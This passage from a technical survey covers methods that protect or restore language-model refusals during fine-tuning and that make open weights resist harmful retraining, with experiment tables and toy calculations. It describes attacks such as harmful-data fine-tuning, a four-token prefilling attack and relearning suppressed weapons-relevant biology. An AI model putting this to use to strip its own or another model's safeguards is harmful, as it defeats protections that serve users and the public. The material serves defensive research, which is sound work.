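GuardSpace almost eliminated the loss of safety without reducing average accuracy. AsFT, the best earlier method, penalizes updates in directions thought to be harmful but does not rule them out. The gap between the methods grew with the share of unsafe training data. As that share rose from zero to 20%, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 9% to 60% with LoRA and from 2% to 21% with AsFT, but never exceeded 4% with GuardSpace.

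The projector accounts for nearly all of the safety benefit. On GSM8K, Llama-2 gave 3.6% unsafe answers with the full method, 5.2% without the special starting values, and 52% without the projector. The unsafe rate also depended on the number of prompts used to build the projector. It was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than about 220. A few hundred prompts therefore covered most of the malicious requests in this test, although unusual kinds of request might need their own examples.

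GuardSpace did less well on Gemma, where fine-tuning with it lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.2% to 70.2%. SafeInstr, an older method that adds safety examples to the training data, gave the same unsafe rate of 2.8% and kept accuracy at 76.2%. Gemma already did so well on GSM8K that there was little to gain from fine-tuning it, and GuardSpace's better average comes from the other two models.

GuardSpace protects against bad training data when a company fine-tunes its own model on customers' data, because the company can keep the projector in place. It doesn't protect against a hostile person who downloads the weights, since they can fine-tune without the projector.

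### Are there separate directions for safety?

Safe LoRA makes the stronger assumption that the main directions of the weight difference between an aligned model and its unaligned predecessor encode safety. It projects LoRA's updates onto these directions when the updates deviate too far from them.

In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with between one and seven billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the supposed safety directions. The two updates kept about the same share of their size. When an equal share was kept, these directions improved mathematics more than random directions did, but they also increased harmfulness more.

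Ponkshe and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of data, with 20% of the examples harmful, and removed the part of the update that lay in the safety directions. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. They conclude that these are simply the directions in which changing the weights has large effects of any kind. This may help explain why Safe LoRA did much worse than GuardSpace.

The finding does not apply as directly to NSPO and GuardSpace, which derive their projectors from the layers' inputs rather than from earlier weight changes. But Ponkshe and colleagues also found that harmful and helpful prompts produce overlapping activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Overlap makes a projector less effective but not useless. In the two-input example, the inputs (3, 4) and (4, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.78, yet the projected update kept half its effect on the second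 input. GuardSpace evidently allowed enough change to the weights for the model to learn three narrow tasks. Fine-tuning on a wide range of tasks would require more change, which the same projector might limit.

### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, and a developer may notice only afterwards. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, try to repair such a model without undoing what it has learned. They use a set of harmless examples whose loss should stay low, and a set of harmful examples whose loss should rise. The problem is to

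maximize L_harmful(θ), subject to L_harmless(θ) ≤ L_harmless(θ_tuned) + 0.1,

where θ_tuned stands for the weights after fine-tuning. This is a loss-neutral move with a stated tolerance of 0.1 in cross-entropy.

The solution uses the curvature of the harmless loss, given by its Hessian H. Let g be the gradient of the harmful loss. Among all steps Δ with the same value of ΔᵀHΔ, the one that most increases the harmful loss is proportional to H⁻¹g, so it goes further in flat directions and less far in sharp ones. Suppose H has curvatures of 100 and 1 in two directions, and g is (1, 1). The step H⁻¹g = (0.01, 1) raises the harmful loss by about 1.01 and the harmless loss by about 0.5. A step along g that raises the harmful loss by the same amount raises the harmless loss by about 12.9. A null-space projector takes this idea to the extreme by allowing free movement in some directions and none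 in the others.

Inverting the Hessian of a whole language model is impractical, so Bach and colleagues estimate the inverse only for the LoRA weights, using a limited record of recent gradients. They control the size of each step separately. They acknowledge that working only with LoRA weights limits how deeply the method can change a model.

They fine-tuned three models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B. Safety is the percentage of 382 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset that led to an unsafe answer, so lower is safer. The last column is the average score on four other benchmarks, which cover science questions, mathematics, toxicity detection and truthfulness. SaLoRA is another method that protects safety during fine-tuning.

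| Version | Unsafe answers | Test loss on Dolly | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.4 | 1.9 | 56.5 |
| LoRA | 25.5 | 1.2 | 51.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.0 | 1.3 | 54.4 |
| SaLoRA | 8.1 | 1.2 | 54.8 |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 3.0 | 1.3 | 54.5 |

Restoration removed most of the unsafe answers while keeping about six sevenths of the loss reduction from fine-tuning. On Qwen 2.5 7B it lowered the unsafe rate from 24.7% to 1.5%, compared with 3.4% for SaLoRA. On Llama-2 7B all three safety methods lowered the rate to zero. Across the three models, test loss on Dolly was 0.1 to 0.2 higher than with ordinary LoRA, so restoration sometimes exceeded the stated tolerance on data outside the constraint.

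Bach and colleagues argue that safety behaviour can be restored because fine-tuning moves it to less influential parts of the weights without erasing it. They compared the loss on individual examples before and after fine-tuning. Across six models, the correlation was between 0.77 and 0.995 for harmful examples and between −0.06 and 0.55 for other examples. Fine-tuning therefore hardly changed which harmful texts the models predicted better or worse, but this is weak evidence about refusals. For Llama-3 8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1 8B, the loss on harmful texts fell only from about 8.5 to 8.1, and such a small shift can accompany a large change in behaviour. The success of the repair is better evidence for their claim than the correlation.

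### What the scores leave out

All these methods hold a model's outputs or average loss fixed on a sample. The benchmarks then test whether the model has kept its abilities elsewhere, mainly in mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions. A model could become worse at long conversations, or at writing in a language missing from the reference data, without these scores changing.

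Refusal rates have a different weakness, because a model that refused every request would score perfectly. The ability benchmarks would reveal a model that refused to do arithmetic, but not one that had stopped answering legitimate questions about medicines or computer security. Detecting the second model requires testing it on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

A refusal can also be easy to get around. Bach and colleagues tested their restored Llama-3.1 model with a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the first few words of a compliant answer and the model continues it. Prefilling just four tokens raised the share of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely from 3.0% to 63.0%. Under the same attack, the share was 78.4% for ordinary LoRA and 47.4% for the model before fine-tuning. Restoration had therefore brought back nearly all of the original refusals, but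 only about half of the resistance to this attack that fine-tuning had removed.

They also moved the weights of a fine-tuned Qwen model in random directions to check whether its refusals survived. The restored model scored 56.1, SaLoRA 32.1 and ordinary LoRA 21.1, where a higher score means the model stays safe over a wider range. Random directions are a mild test, however, because further fine-tuning moves the weights in directions that reduce its own loss, and refusals may be most fragile in those directions.

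## Why protected directions do not stay protected

Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that the model answered unsafely rose from 7% to 64%, while its score on MMLU fell only from 74% to 70%. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) lists two proposed explanations: safety training is brittle, and the original model resists it. Many defences try to find the weight directions that refusals depend on and prevent fine-tuning from changing the weights along them.

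*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first considers an update in a random direction. If refusals depend on a d-dimensional subspace in a model with n weights, about d/n of the update's squared length falls in that subspace. With 1,000 sensitive dimensions and three billion weights, this is one part in three million, which suggests that such defences should hardly be necessary against random updates.

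Fine-tuning updates follow the gradient of a loss, though, so they aren't random. Springer and colleagues argue that even if this gradient misses the sensitive subspace at first, the curvature of the loss can bend the training path into it.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues treat each safety behaviour as a skill and measure it by the average log-probability the model gives to the ideal responses. They define the damage from fine-tuning as the fall in this average. They assume that the model starts with exactly the ideal probabilities, although they show that a weaker assumption is enough. A small change δ to the starting weights θ* then causes damage of about ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix for that skill.

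Let P be the projection onto the d directions in which F has its largest eigenvalues. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ*, and H the Hessian of that loss. The *Alignment Instability Condition* has three parts:

1. Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to at most ε.
2. Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, so fine-tuning starts by moving almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace.
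3. Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, so the path bends into the subspace as the weights move.

The theory models fine-tuning as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, in which the weights move with velocity −g(θ). This velocity changes as the gradient changes, and its initial rate of change is Hg. After a time t, the weights have therefore moved by

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + ½t²Hg + O(t³),

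where O(t³) stands for terms of order t³ or smaller. The first term contributes almost nothing inside the sensitive subspace, but the second can. Springer and colleagues prove that

‖F^½P(θ(t) − θ*)‖ ≥ ½γt² − cεt − O(t³),

where c is the square root of F's largest eigenvalue. The drift into the subspace thus grows as t² once the middle term becomes small by comparison. Damage depends on the square of the drift, so they conclude that it grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling t then multiplies the damage by 16. If the gradient overlapped with the subspace from the start, the drift would grow as t and the damage as t², so doubling t would only quadruple it.

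A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this happens. Both weights start at zero, the safety damage is 50y², and the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.2xy. The initial gradient is (−1, 0), so fine-tuning at first changes only x, which is harmless. But as x grows, the gradient gains a y component of −0.2x, and fine-tuning starts to change y too. After training for a short time t, x is approximately t and y is approximately 0.1t², so the damage is about 0.5t⁴, which is 0.03 at t = 0.5 and 0.5 at t = 1.

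### What the theory proves

The growth of the drift follows from the condition, but the argument that this drift causes damage is incomplete. The formula ½δᵀFδ omits terms of order ‖δ‖³. Since the weights move a distance proportional to t, these terms can be of order t³. When t is small, this is larger than the predicted damage, which is of order t⁴, so the omitted terms could cancel it.

Suppose the safe weights in the example lie along a curved valley, so that the damage is 50(y − 0.1x²)². F is unchanged at the starting point, and all three parts of the condition still hold. But the path now bends with the valley, and the damage at t = 1 is less than 0.0001 instead of 0.5. In an appendix, Springer and colleagues let the sensitive directions rotate as the weights move, and also require the curvature coupling to outweigh the rotation, which it does not do in the curved valley. The condition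 therefore makes fourth-power damage plausible but does not guarantee it.

The theorem also describes ordinary fine-tuning, without a projector. In the first example, a projector that removed the y part of every update would keep y at zero and prevent all the damage. More generally, if no update has a component in a fixed subspace, their sum has none either. A fixed projector can still fail if safety starts to depend on new directions. In the curved valley, keeping y at zero while x grows causes damage of 0.5x⁴. The argument against fixed projectors therefore depends on the rotation of the sensitive subspace, which the theorem treats as a correction rather than the main cause of damage.

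Rotation is less of a problem for methods that hold a layer's outputs constant on chosen prompts. GuardSpace does this, as does *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies a projector to every weight update during fine-tuning. The constraint on those prompts holds however far the weights move, although in practice small projection errors can add up.

### What the experiments measured

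Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. They estimated the Fisher matrix for each block of weights from the gradients on 100 safe answers, after compressing each gradient to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the others, as the first part of the condition requires. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the small sample accounts for some of this concentration.

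They then fine-tuned both models on seven data sets, gave them 520 harmful requests, and had Gemini-2.5-Flash rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The selected Alpaca examples are ordinary instructions that earlier researchers picked because their gradients resemble those of harmful data.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, LoRA | Qwen, all weights | LLaMA, LoRA | LLaMA, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
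| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| School mathematics, 100 random examples | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Financial advice that is too risky | 3.94 | 3.78 | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Medical advice that is wrong or poor | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
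| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Fine-tuning on harmless data made Qwen considerably more harmful. Springer and colleagues conclude that some damage is unavoidable, but LLaMA's harmfulness score did not rise when they fine-tuned it with LoRA on dialogue summaries or mathematics.

To see whether geometry explains these differences, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, vᵀFv, where v is the compressed weight change. When they fine-tuned all the weights, the score was high for the bad advice and the openly harmful data, and low for the ordinary data. But it did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples from the ordinary data, even though those examples made both models much more harmful. This failure matters because the theory is meant to explain how harmless text causes damage. They suggest that the compression added noise or that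 Alpaca is unusually varied. The score also rises with the size of the weight change, so a high score may partly reflect how far a data set moved the weights.

With LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness. One suggested reason is that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, which makes the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. Another is that the score leaves out curvature coupling, which may matter more under LoRA. The second explanation would fit the theory, but the experiments do not test it.

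Springer and colleagues did not test the fourth-power law. They measured harmfulness only after fine-tuning, and found the curvature coupling impractical to compute. One could test the law directly by saving the weights at times t, 2t and 4t and checking whether the drop in log-probability on ideal responses grows 16-fold with each doubling of time. The sudden safety failures in earlier studies are weak evidence for the law, because even a gradual change in probabilities can abruptly turn a refusal into a compliant answer.

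### Updating the protected directions

A defender can respond to rotation by re-estimating the sensitive directions as the weights move. Suppose fine-tuning has to move x from 0 to 1 in the curved valley. A projector fixed at the start allows damage of 0.5. Recomputing it before each of ten equal steps reduces the final damage to 0.005, because each step moves only slightly off the valley floor.

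Existing methods differ in how often they recompute the protected directions. The method in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), which studies models that screen the behaviour of AI agents, computes a safety subspace once and keeps it fixed throughout fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues, who protect general ability instead of safety, recompute their directions during training. Each recomputation requires one extra gradient per reference data set, and the protection becomes less accurate until the next one.

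In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured the benefit of updating the protected directions between fine-tuning tasks. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and programming in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. For every LoRA layer, they computed a Fisher matrix on 500 safety examples and found the directions that made up 90% of its trace, about eight per layer on average. They protected these directions by removing most of the fine-tuning gradient in them. After each subject, they recomputed the directions and merged them with the old ones. SafeAnchor also penalizes changes to the model's outputs on the safety examples, and briefly retrains the model on them if refusals fall too far.

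The safety score in the table averages refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, with 100 as the best possible result.

| Method | Safety | Average score on the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| SafeAnchor without updated directions | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

Updating the directions improved safety by five points, but fixed directions and SafeAnchor's other safeguards together still prevented about three quarters of the safety loss. Even with updating, safety fell by about two points per subject and was 81.6 after two more subjects. The directions were updated only between subjects, so more frequent updates might have slowed the decline further.

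Ordinary LoRA lost 13 points of safety after the first subject and 30 after the second, which is far less than a 16-fold increase. This does not refute the fourth-power law, because the law covers only the start of fine-tuning and measures damage in log-probability.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

Updating the projector is useful only if the model can learn new tasks without using the directions on which safety depends. Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main directions of alignment training amplify useful and harmful learning alike. They also looked for other directions that might be specific to safety, by comparing the weight changes from alignment training, fine-tuning on mathematics and fine-tuning on harmful answers. If safety had its own subspace, the changes from alignment training and from fine-tuning on harmful answers should overlap the most, since one strengthens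 safety and the other weakens it.

The changes from fine-tuning on mathematics and on harmful answers overlapped the most. When the researchers replaced general alignment training with training purely on safety, the resulting changes overlapped more with those from mathematics than with those from harmful answers. The models' activations on two sets of harmful prompts sometimes had less in common with each other than with the activations on mathematics problems.

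Other researchers have a more favourable view of safety subspaces. *LoX* (2025) defines a safety subspace by the main directions of the alignment update, and proposes that fine-tuning reduces safety by counteracting them. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradients from different safety examples lie mostly in a few shared directions, and that one general refusal example gives nearly the same update direction as a whole batch.

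These results are compatible if a small set of directions strongly affects both safety and other abilities. *Safety at One Shot* provides evidence that safety gradients are concentrated, while Ponkshe and colleagues argue that safety is not separate from other abilities. The first part of Springer and colleagues' condition requires concentration, but a shared subspace would undermine the second part. If useful tasks rely on the same directions as refusals, their gradients probably overlap with the sensitive subspace from the start. Damage would then begin in proportion to t², without any contribution from curvature. Ponkshe and colleagues compared completed weight changes rather than initial gradients, so their results make this early overlap likely but do not prove it.

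The studies disagree about how much protection reduces usefulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that projection is unlikely to reduce harmfulness without a comparable loss of usefulness, whereas SafeAnchor lost only about one point on the new subjects. One possible reason is that Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions from a finished update, while SafeAnchor restricted the gradient during fine-tuning, which let the model learn the task in another way. SafeAnchor also took its directions from gradients on safety examples instead of from the difference between two models.

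### Safety basins

Another way to study the problem is to change the weights deliberately and see when refusals fail. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested this on four chat models with seven or eight billion weights each. They moved the weights in random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer, and tested the models on 80 harmful requests at various distances. Refusals hardly changed near the original weights, but disappeared abruptly beyond a certain distance. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals hold a *safety basin*. In contrast, the models' scores on tests of mathematics, history and policy declined gradually with distance from the original weights.

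The flat centre of the basin is consistent with the calculation that small random updates should do little harm. Fine-tuning on harmful data moves the model out of the basin much more efficiently than random updates do. Ten harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of unsafe answers on 520 requests from 0.2% to 85.2%. When Peng and colleagues combined 100 harmful examples with 100 safe ones, the rate stayed at 0.2%.

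They also proposed a score called VISAGE, which averages a model's safety over random weight changes of up to half the size of its weights. Llama-2 scored 85 and Vicuna, another chat model built on the same pretrained weights, scored 73. After fine-tuning on the same ten harmful examples, 85% of Llama-2's answers were unsafe, compared with 89% of Vicuna's. Two models with such similar outcomes are little evidence that the score predicts the risk of fine-tuning.

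In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the alignment direction (the difference between the weights of an aligned model and its unaligned predecessor) with the harmful direction (the weight change from fine-tuning on harmful data). The table shows, on a relative scale, how far each model could move before it became unsafe.

| Direction | Llama-2-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
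| Alignment | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Harmful | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |

The models could move between 13 and 67 times as far along the alignment direction, a pattern that Yang, Zhang and colleagues call a *narrow safety basin*. They also found that the harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, so they treat perpendicular movement as dangerous, and AsFT penalizes it.

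This generalization conflicts with the results of Peng and colleagues. In a space with billions of dimensions, almost any random direction is nearly at right angles to the alignment direction, yet the models stayed safe when their weights moved a considerable distance in random directions. Most directions in this region therefore do little damage, and the harmful one is unusually dangerous.

AsFT nevertheless worked well in tests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on four tasks, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. The average rate of unsafe answers was 35.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 6.9% with AsFT, while the average task score rose from 63.1 to 65.6. Part of the benefit may come from limiting how far the weights move, because the penalty applies to nearly every direction.

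AsFT favours movement along the alignment direction, while SafeAnchor does almost the opposite and prevents movement along directions that matter for safety. Both can be right, because the directions a model moved in to become safe need not include those in which it is now most fragile. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that the main alignment directions also amplify harmful learning, so keeping an update within them is not enough to make it safe.

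### More data weakens the protection

Guo, Chen and colleagues tested LoRA and ASAM, two methods that limit damage without identifying a safety subspace. ASAM is a version of SAM that adjusts its weight perturbations to the scale of the weights. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 10,000 further refusals, until neither model answered any of the harmful test requests unsafely. They then fine-tuned the models on 100 or 5,000 harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning.

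| Method | Llama, 100 examples | Llama, 5,000 examples | Qwen, 100 examples | Qwen, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights | 59.6 | 67.6 | 67.5 | 57.6 |
| ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 | 24.5 | 34.2 |
| LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

LoRA and ASAM both helped, but neither kept the models safe after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, though LoRA still did much better than ordinary fine-tuning. ASAM helped less reliably. The version of Qwen without the extra refusals gave 60% unsafe answers with ASAM and 58% without it. The models were also not matched on how much they had learned from Alpaca, so LoRA may have preserved safety partly by learning less.

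Ordinary fine-tuning also damaged Llama's general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 63% to 47% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The LoRA results are better evidence that refusals can weaken without a loss of general ability. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, Llama answered 31% of the harmful requests unsafely, but its MMLU score was still 63%.

Choosing the training examples carefully reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The original Llama model gave 76% unsafe answers after training on 100 random Alpaca examples, and 53% after training on the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. This is consistent with Springer and colleagues' view that avoiding the most dangerous directions at the start is not enough, although low resemblance to harmful gradients is not the same as initial orthogonality to those directions.

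The two studies differ on whether an aligned model is sharp. Springer and colleagues attribute the fragility of refusals to sharp curvature at the aligned weights. Guo, Chen and colleagues found that safety training had made the largest Fisher eigenvalues for safety about 100 times smaller in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then increased the largest eigenvalue in part of the final layer 11-fold, compared with only 1.2-fold for a model and test based on science questions. A defender who measured the sensitive directions only before fine-tuning might therefore miss some that matter later.

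This rise in sharpness may not cause the loss of refusals. The Fisher estimate uses the model's gradients on written refusals, which are small when the model assigns the refusals high probability and grow as that probability falls. The sharpness could therefore rise because the refusals have weakened.

Guo, Chen and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models still detect harmful requests, but that their last layers no longer turn this signal into a refusal. Replacing the final layer's state with the safe model's restored 97% of the original preference for refusing. This result is weak evidence that the final layer is responsible, because that state almost completely determines the model's next word.

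The fact that refusals are easy to restore is better evidence that much of the safety training survives fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to zero, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless ones. Even without further training, beginning Llama's answers with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. A company that fine-tunes its own model may therefore find it easier to restore refusals afterwards than to preserve them perfectly during fine-tuning.

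## Making a model hard to fine-tune without changing its outputs

A company that fine-tunes its own model can restore lost refusals afterwards, but if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and train them on any data, and the developer can't restore refusals in those copies. The developer can estimate the danger before release. Wallace et al. (2026) did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by training OpenAI's gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. A more ambitious aim is to publish weights that behave like the original but resist harmful training.

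In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to make a model hard to fine-tune by using an exact symmetry, which keeps the outputs and the loss the same on any data, apart from rounding errors. The symmetry changes the curvature of the loss, which limits how fast anyone can train the model further.

### How curvature limits training speed

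If the curvature of the loss never exceeds h, a gradient descent step of size η lowers the loss by at least

η(1 − ηh/2)‖g‖²,

where g is the gradient, as *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) sets out. The guarantee disappears when η reaches 2/h. It is strongest at η = 1/h, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2h), so doubling the curvature halves the guaranteed progress per step.

In the toy model f = abx, the largest stable step size is about 50 times smaller at weights (a, b) = (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). With small steps, however, the model starting at (10, 0.1) learned a new target for ab faster, because it had to move in the steep direction. High curvature slows training only when the new task also requires movement in a flatter direction.

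Suppose the model has a second input z with weight c, so that f = abx + cz. The two inputs are uncorrelated, each with a mean square of 1. The loss is half the mean squared error, and fine-tuning has to change c but not ab. The curvature along c is 1 in both models. At a step size of 1/h, the flat model halves its error in c at each step, so the error falls a hundredfold in 7 steps. The sharp model removes only 1% of the error per step and takes about 460 steps to achieve the same reduction. A step size of 0.1 would reduce the sharp model's error in c faster, but any slight error in ab would at first grow ninefold with each step.

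Small steps also slow training in real networks. In one experiment in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), training took 3,700 steps at a step size small enough to stay below the stability limit throughout, and 1,000 steps at a larger step size.

That experiment also shows that the loss can still come down, with oscillations, when training exceeds the limit. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* proves convergence in one such setting. Other optimizers have similar limits based on different measures of curvature, according to *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (2026). A defender therefore has to raise the curvature far beyond the point where the simple formula predicts instability.

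### Spectral deformation

The Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so Rosati and colleagues relate its size to the singular values of a single weight matrix. Any matrix W can be written as

W = UΣVᵀ,

where U and V only rotate or reflect, and Σ is diagonal. The entries of Σ are the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the amount by which W stretches its input in each of a set of perpendicular directions.

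A network with three weights in a row, f = w₃w₂w₁x, shows the connection with curvature. Its second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₃ is w₂x, so a large middle weight produces large curvature. When the weights are matrices, some blocks of the Hessian have the form AWB, where A and B depend on the data and the rest of the network. The largest singular value of the Hessian H then satisfies

σ₁(H) ≥ σᵣ(A) · σ₁(W) · σₛ(B) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

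for any r and s. The angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure how well the direction that W stretches most lines up with the directions that matter in A and B. If either cosine is zero, the bound says nothing. In small three-layer networks with a middle singular value of 1,000, the bound averaged 309 and the true value 580.

The bound applies to the curvature of the network's output. Rosati and colleagues argue that it carries over to the loss while the model still fits the new data poorly, which they expect at the start of fine-tuning.

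Spectral deformation multiplies the largest singular values of W by a number α, which gives a new matrix W′ = UΣ′Vᵀ. This alone would ruin the model. In a ReLU network, a neighbouring layer could absorb the change, as in the rescaling symmetry, but most language models use activations that do not allow this. The method therefore adds a compensating layer C directly after W′, with no activation in between:

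C = UΣ(Σ′)⁻¹Uᵀ, so that CW′ = UΣVᵀ = W.

For example, say W stretches two directions by 3 and 1, and α = 1,000 applies only to the first. Then W′ stretches them by 3,000 and 1, and C shrinks the first by a factor of 1,000. With α = 10, the same operation changes the toy model's weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). The sharpness of that model becomes α² + 1/α², which is about 100 million when α = 10,000.

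The proof that deformation raises the curvature has a gap because it uses a block of the Hessian that does not grow. In that block, C and W′ appear side by side and multiply back to W. Other blocks do grow, including the one in the numerical check.

The defender chooses α to make training diverge at every learning rate above the lowest one at which the model still learns. That lowest rate is around 10⁻⁶ for many language models, which suggests an α of about a million, though a smaller one was often enough. The operation requires no training and took under 15 seconds for ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights. Each altered layer needs an extra matrix, so altering every layer can double the model's size.

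### Relearning hazardous knowledge

The main experiment used a version of Llama-3.1-8B in which ELM, an existing method, had suppressed knowledge of biology relevant to weapons. This had reduced the model's accuracy on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio to 20%. Rosati and colleagues enlarged 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers, then fine-tuned the model on questions from the test to try to restore the knowledge.

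A run ended when accuracy on held-out questions passed 60%, when the model collapsed, or after 510 steps. Collapse meant that perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, had doubled. The table shows the average number of steps and the final accuracy over three runs.

| Learning rate | Not deformed | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 120 steps, 62% | 176 steps, 42% (some runs collapsed) | 13 steps, 20% (all collapsed) |
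| 10⁻⁵ | 26 steps, 66% | 16 steps, 24% (all collapsed) | 10 steps, 22% (all collapsed) |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33 steps, 65% | 10 steps, 22% (all collapsed) | 10 steps, 19% (all collapsed) |

With a multiplier of 10,000, the model collapsed almost immediately at every learning rate tested and never relearned the material. The multiplier hardly changed the model's ordinary abilities before fine-tuning, as expected from an exact symmetry. Even with a multiplier of a billion, no score on the four general benchmarks (MMLU, Winogrande, ARC and HellaSwag) moved by more than one point.

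Ten earlier defences did much worse, although not all of them were designed to resist relearning. Nine were tested at the lowest learning rate, and seven of those lasted all 510 steps. At the highest learning rate, all ten failed, and their average times to failure ranged from 20 to 126 steps.

The last model to fail came from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which removed hazardous material from the pretraining data. That paper reports that its models resisted more adversarial fine-tuning than any earlier work had tested. Both results can be right, because an attack's strength depends on its learning rate as well as its length. More broadly, *TamperBench* (2026) notes that studies of tamper resistance are hard to compare because they use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success.

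### When collapse counts as success

Rosati and colleagues count a collapsed model as a success for the defender, because an attacker wants a model that works. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) likewise groups spectral deformation with defences meant to make malicious fine-tuning damage the model. But in the experiments, training mostly broke the model, whereas the theory predicts that training will be slow. The relearning runs also stopped at 510 steps, so they give little evidence about an attacker who trains much longer at a very low learning rate.

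When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on harmful questions and answers instead, some runs with a multiplier of 10,000 avoided collapse at every learning rate except the highest, and only a multiplier of a million made every run collapse. The harmfulness scores in this test are hard to interpret because the automated classifier sometimes labels garbled text as harmful.

A multiplier that is too small can help an attacker, because larger gradients speed up learning as long as training remains stable, as in the toy model. Without a multiplier, GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, took 580 steps of LoRA fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ to give harmful answers to over 60% of test questions. With a multiplier of 1,000, runs ended after an average of 16 steps, and not all of them collapsed. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run had collapsed by step 10.

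Optimizers that take curvature into account did not get around the defence either. Muon performed best on the relearning task, but all its runs collapsed at a multiplier of 100,000. One explanation is that deformation also makes the curvature change rapidly as the weights move, so a correction based on the current weights soon becomes wrong.

The image experiments used the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 after another method had removed its ability to produce nudity. After LoRA training on 50 explicit images, the undefended model produced nudity in 119 of about 200 test images. An earlier defence, IMMA, reduced this to 62. Spectral deformation reduced it to zero when applied to all 48 matrices linking the text prompt to the image, but only to 103 when applied to one.

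A retrained model can have a count of zero and no longer make usable pictures. In a similar test on relearning Van Gogh's style, the retrained model produced only black images at the strongest settings. In that test, a multiplier of 10,000 gave no protection at the lowest learning rates, but a multiplier of a million still worked.

### Slowing only harmful training

Spectral deformation obstructs all fine-tuning, including the harmless fine-tuning that many people download open weights to do. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, look for a more selective defence. They use the condition number, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest nonzero curvature. In the toy model with the extra weight c, it is 2 for the flat version and 100 for the sharp one.

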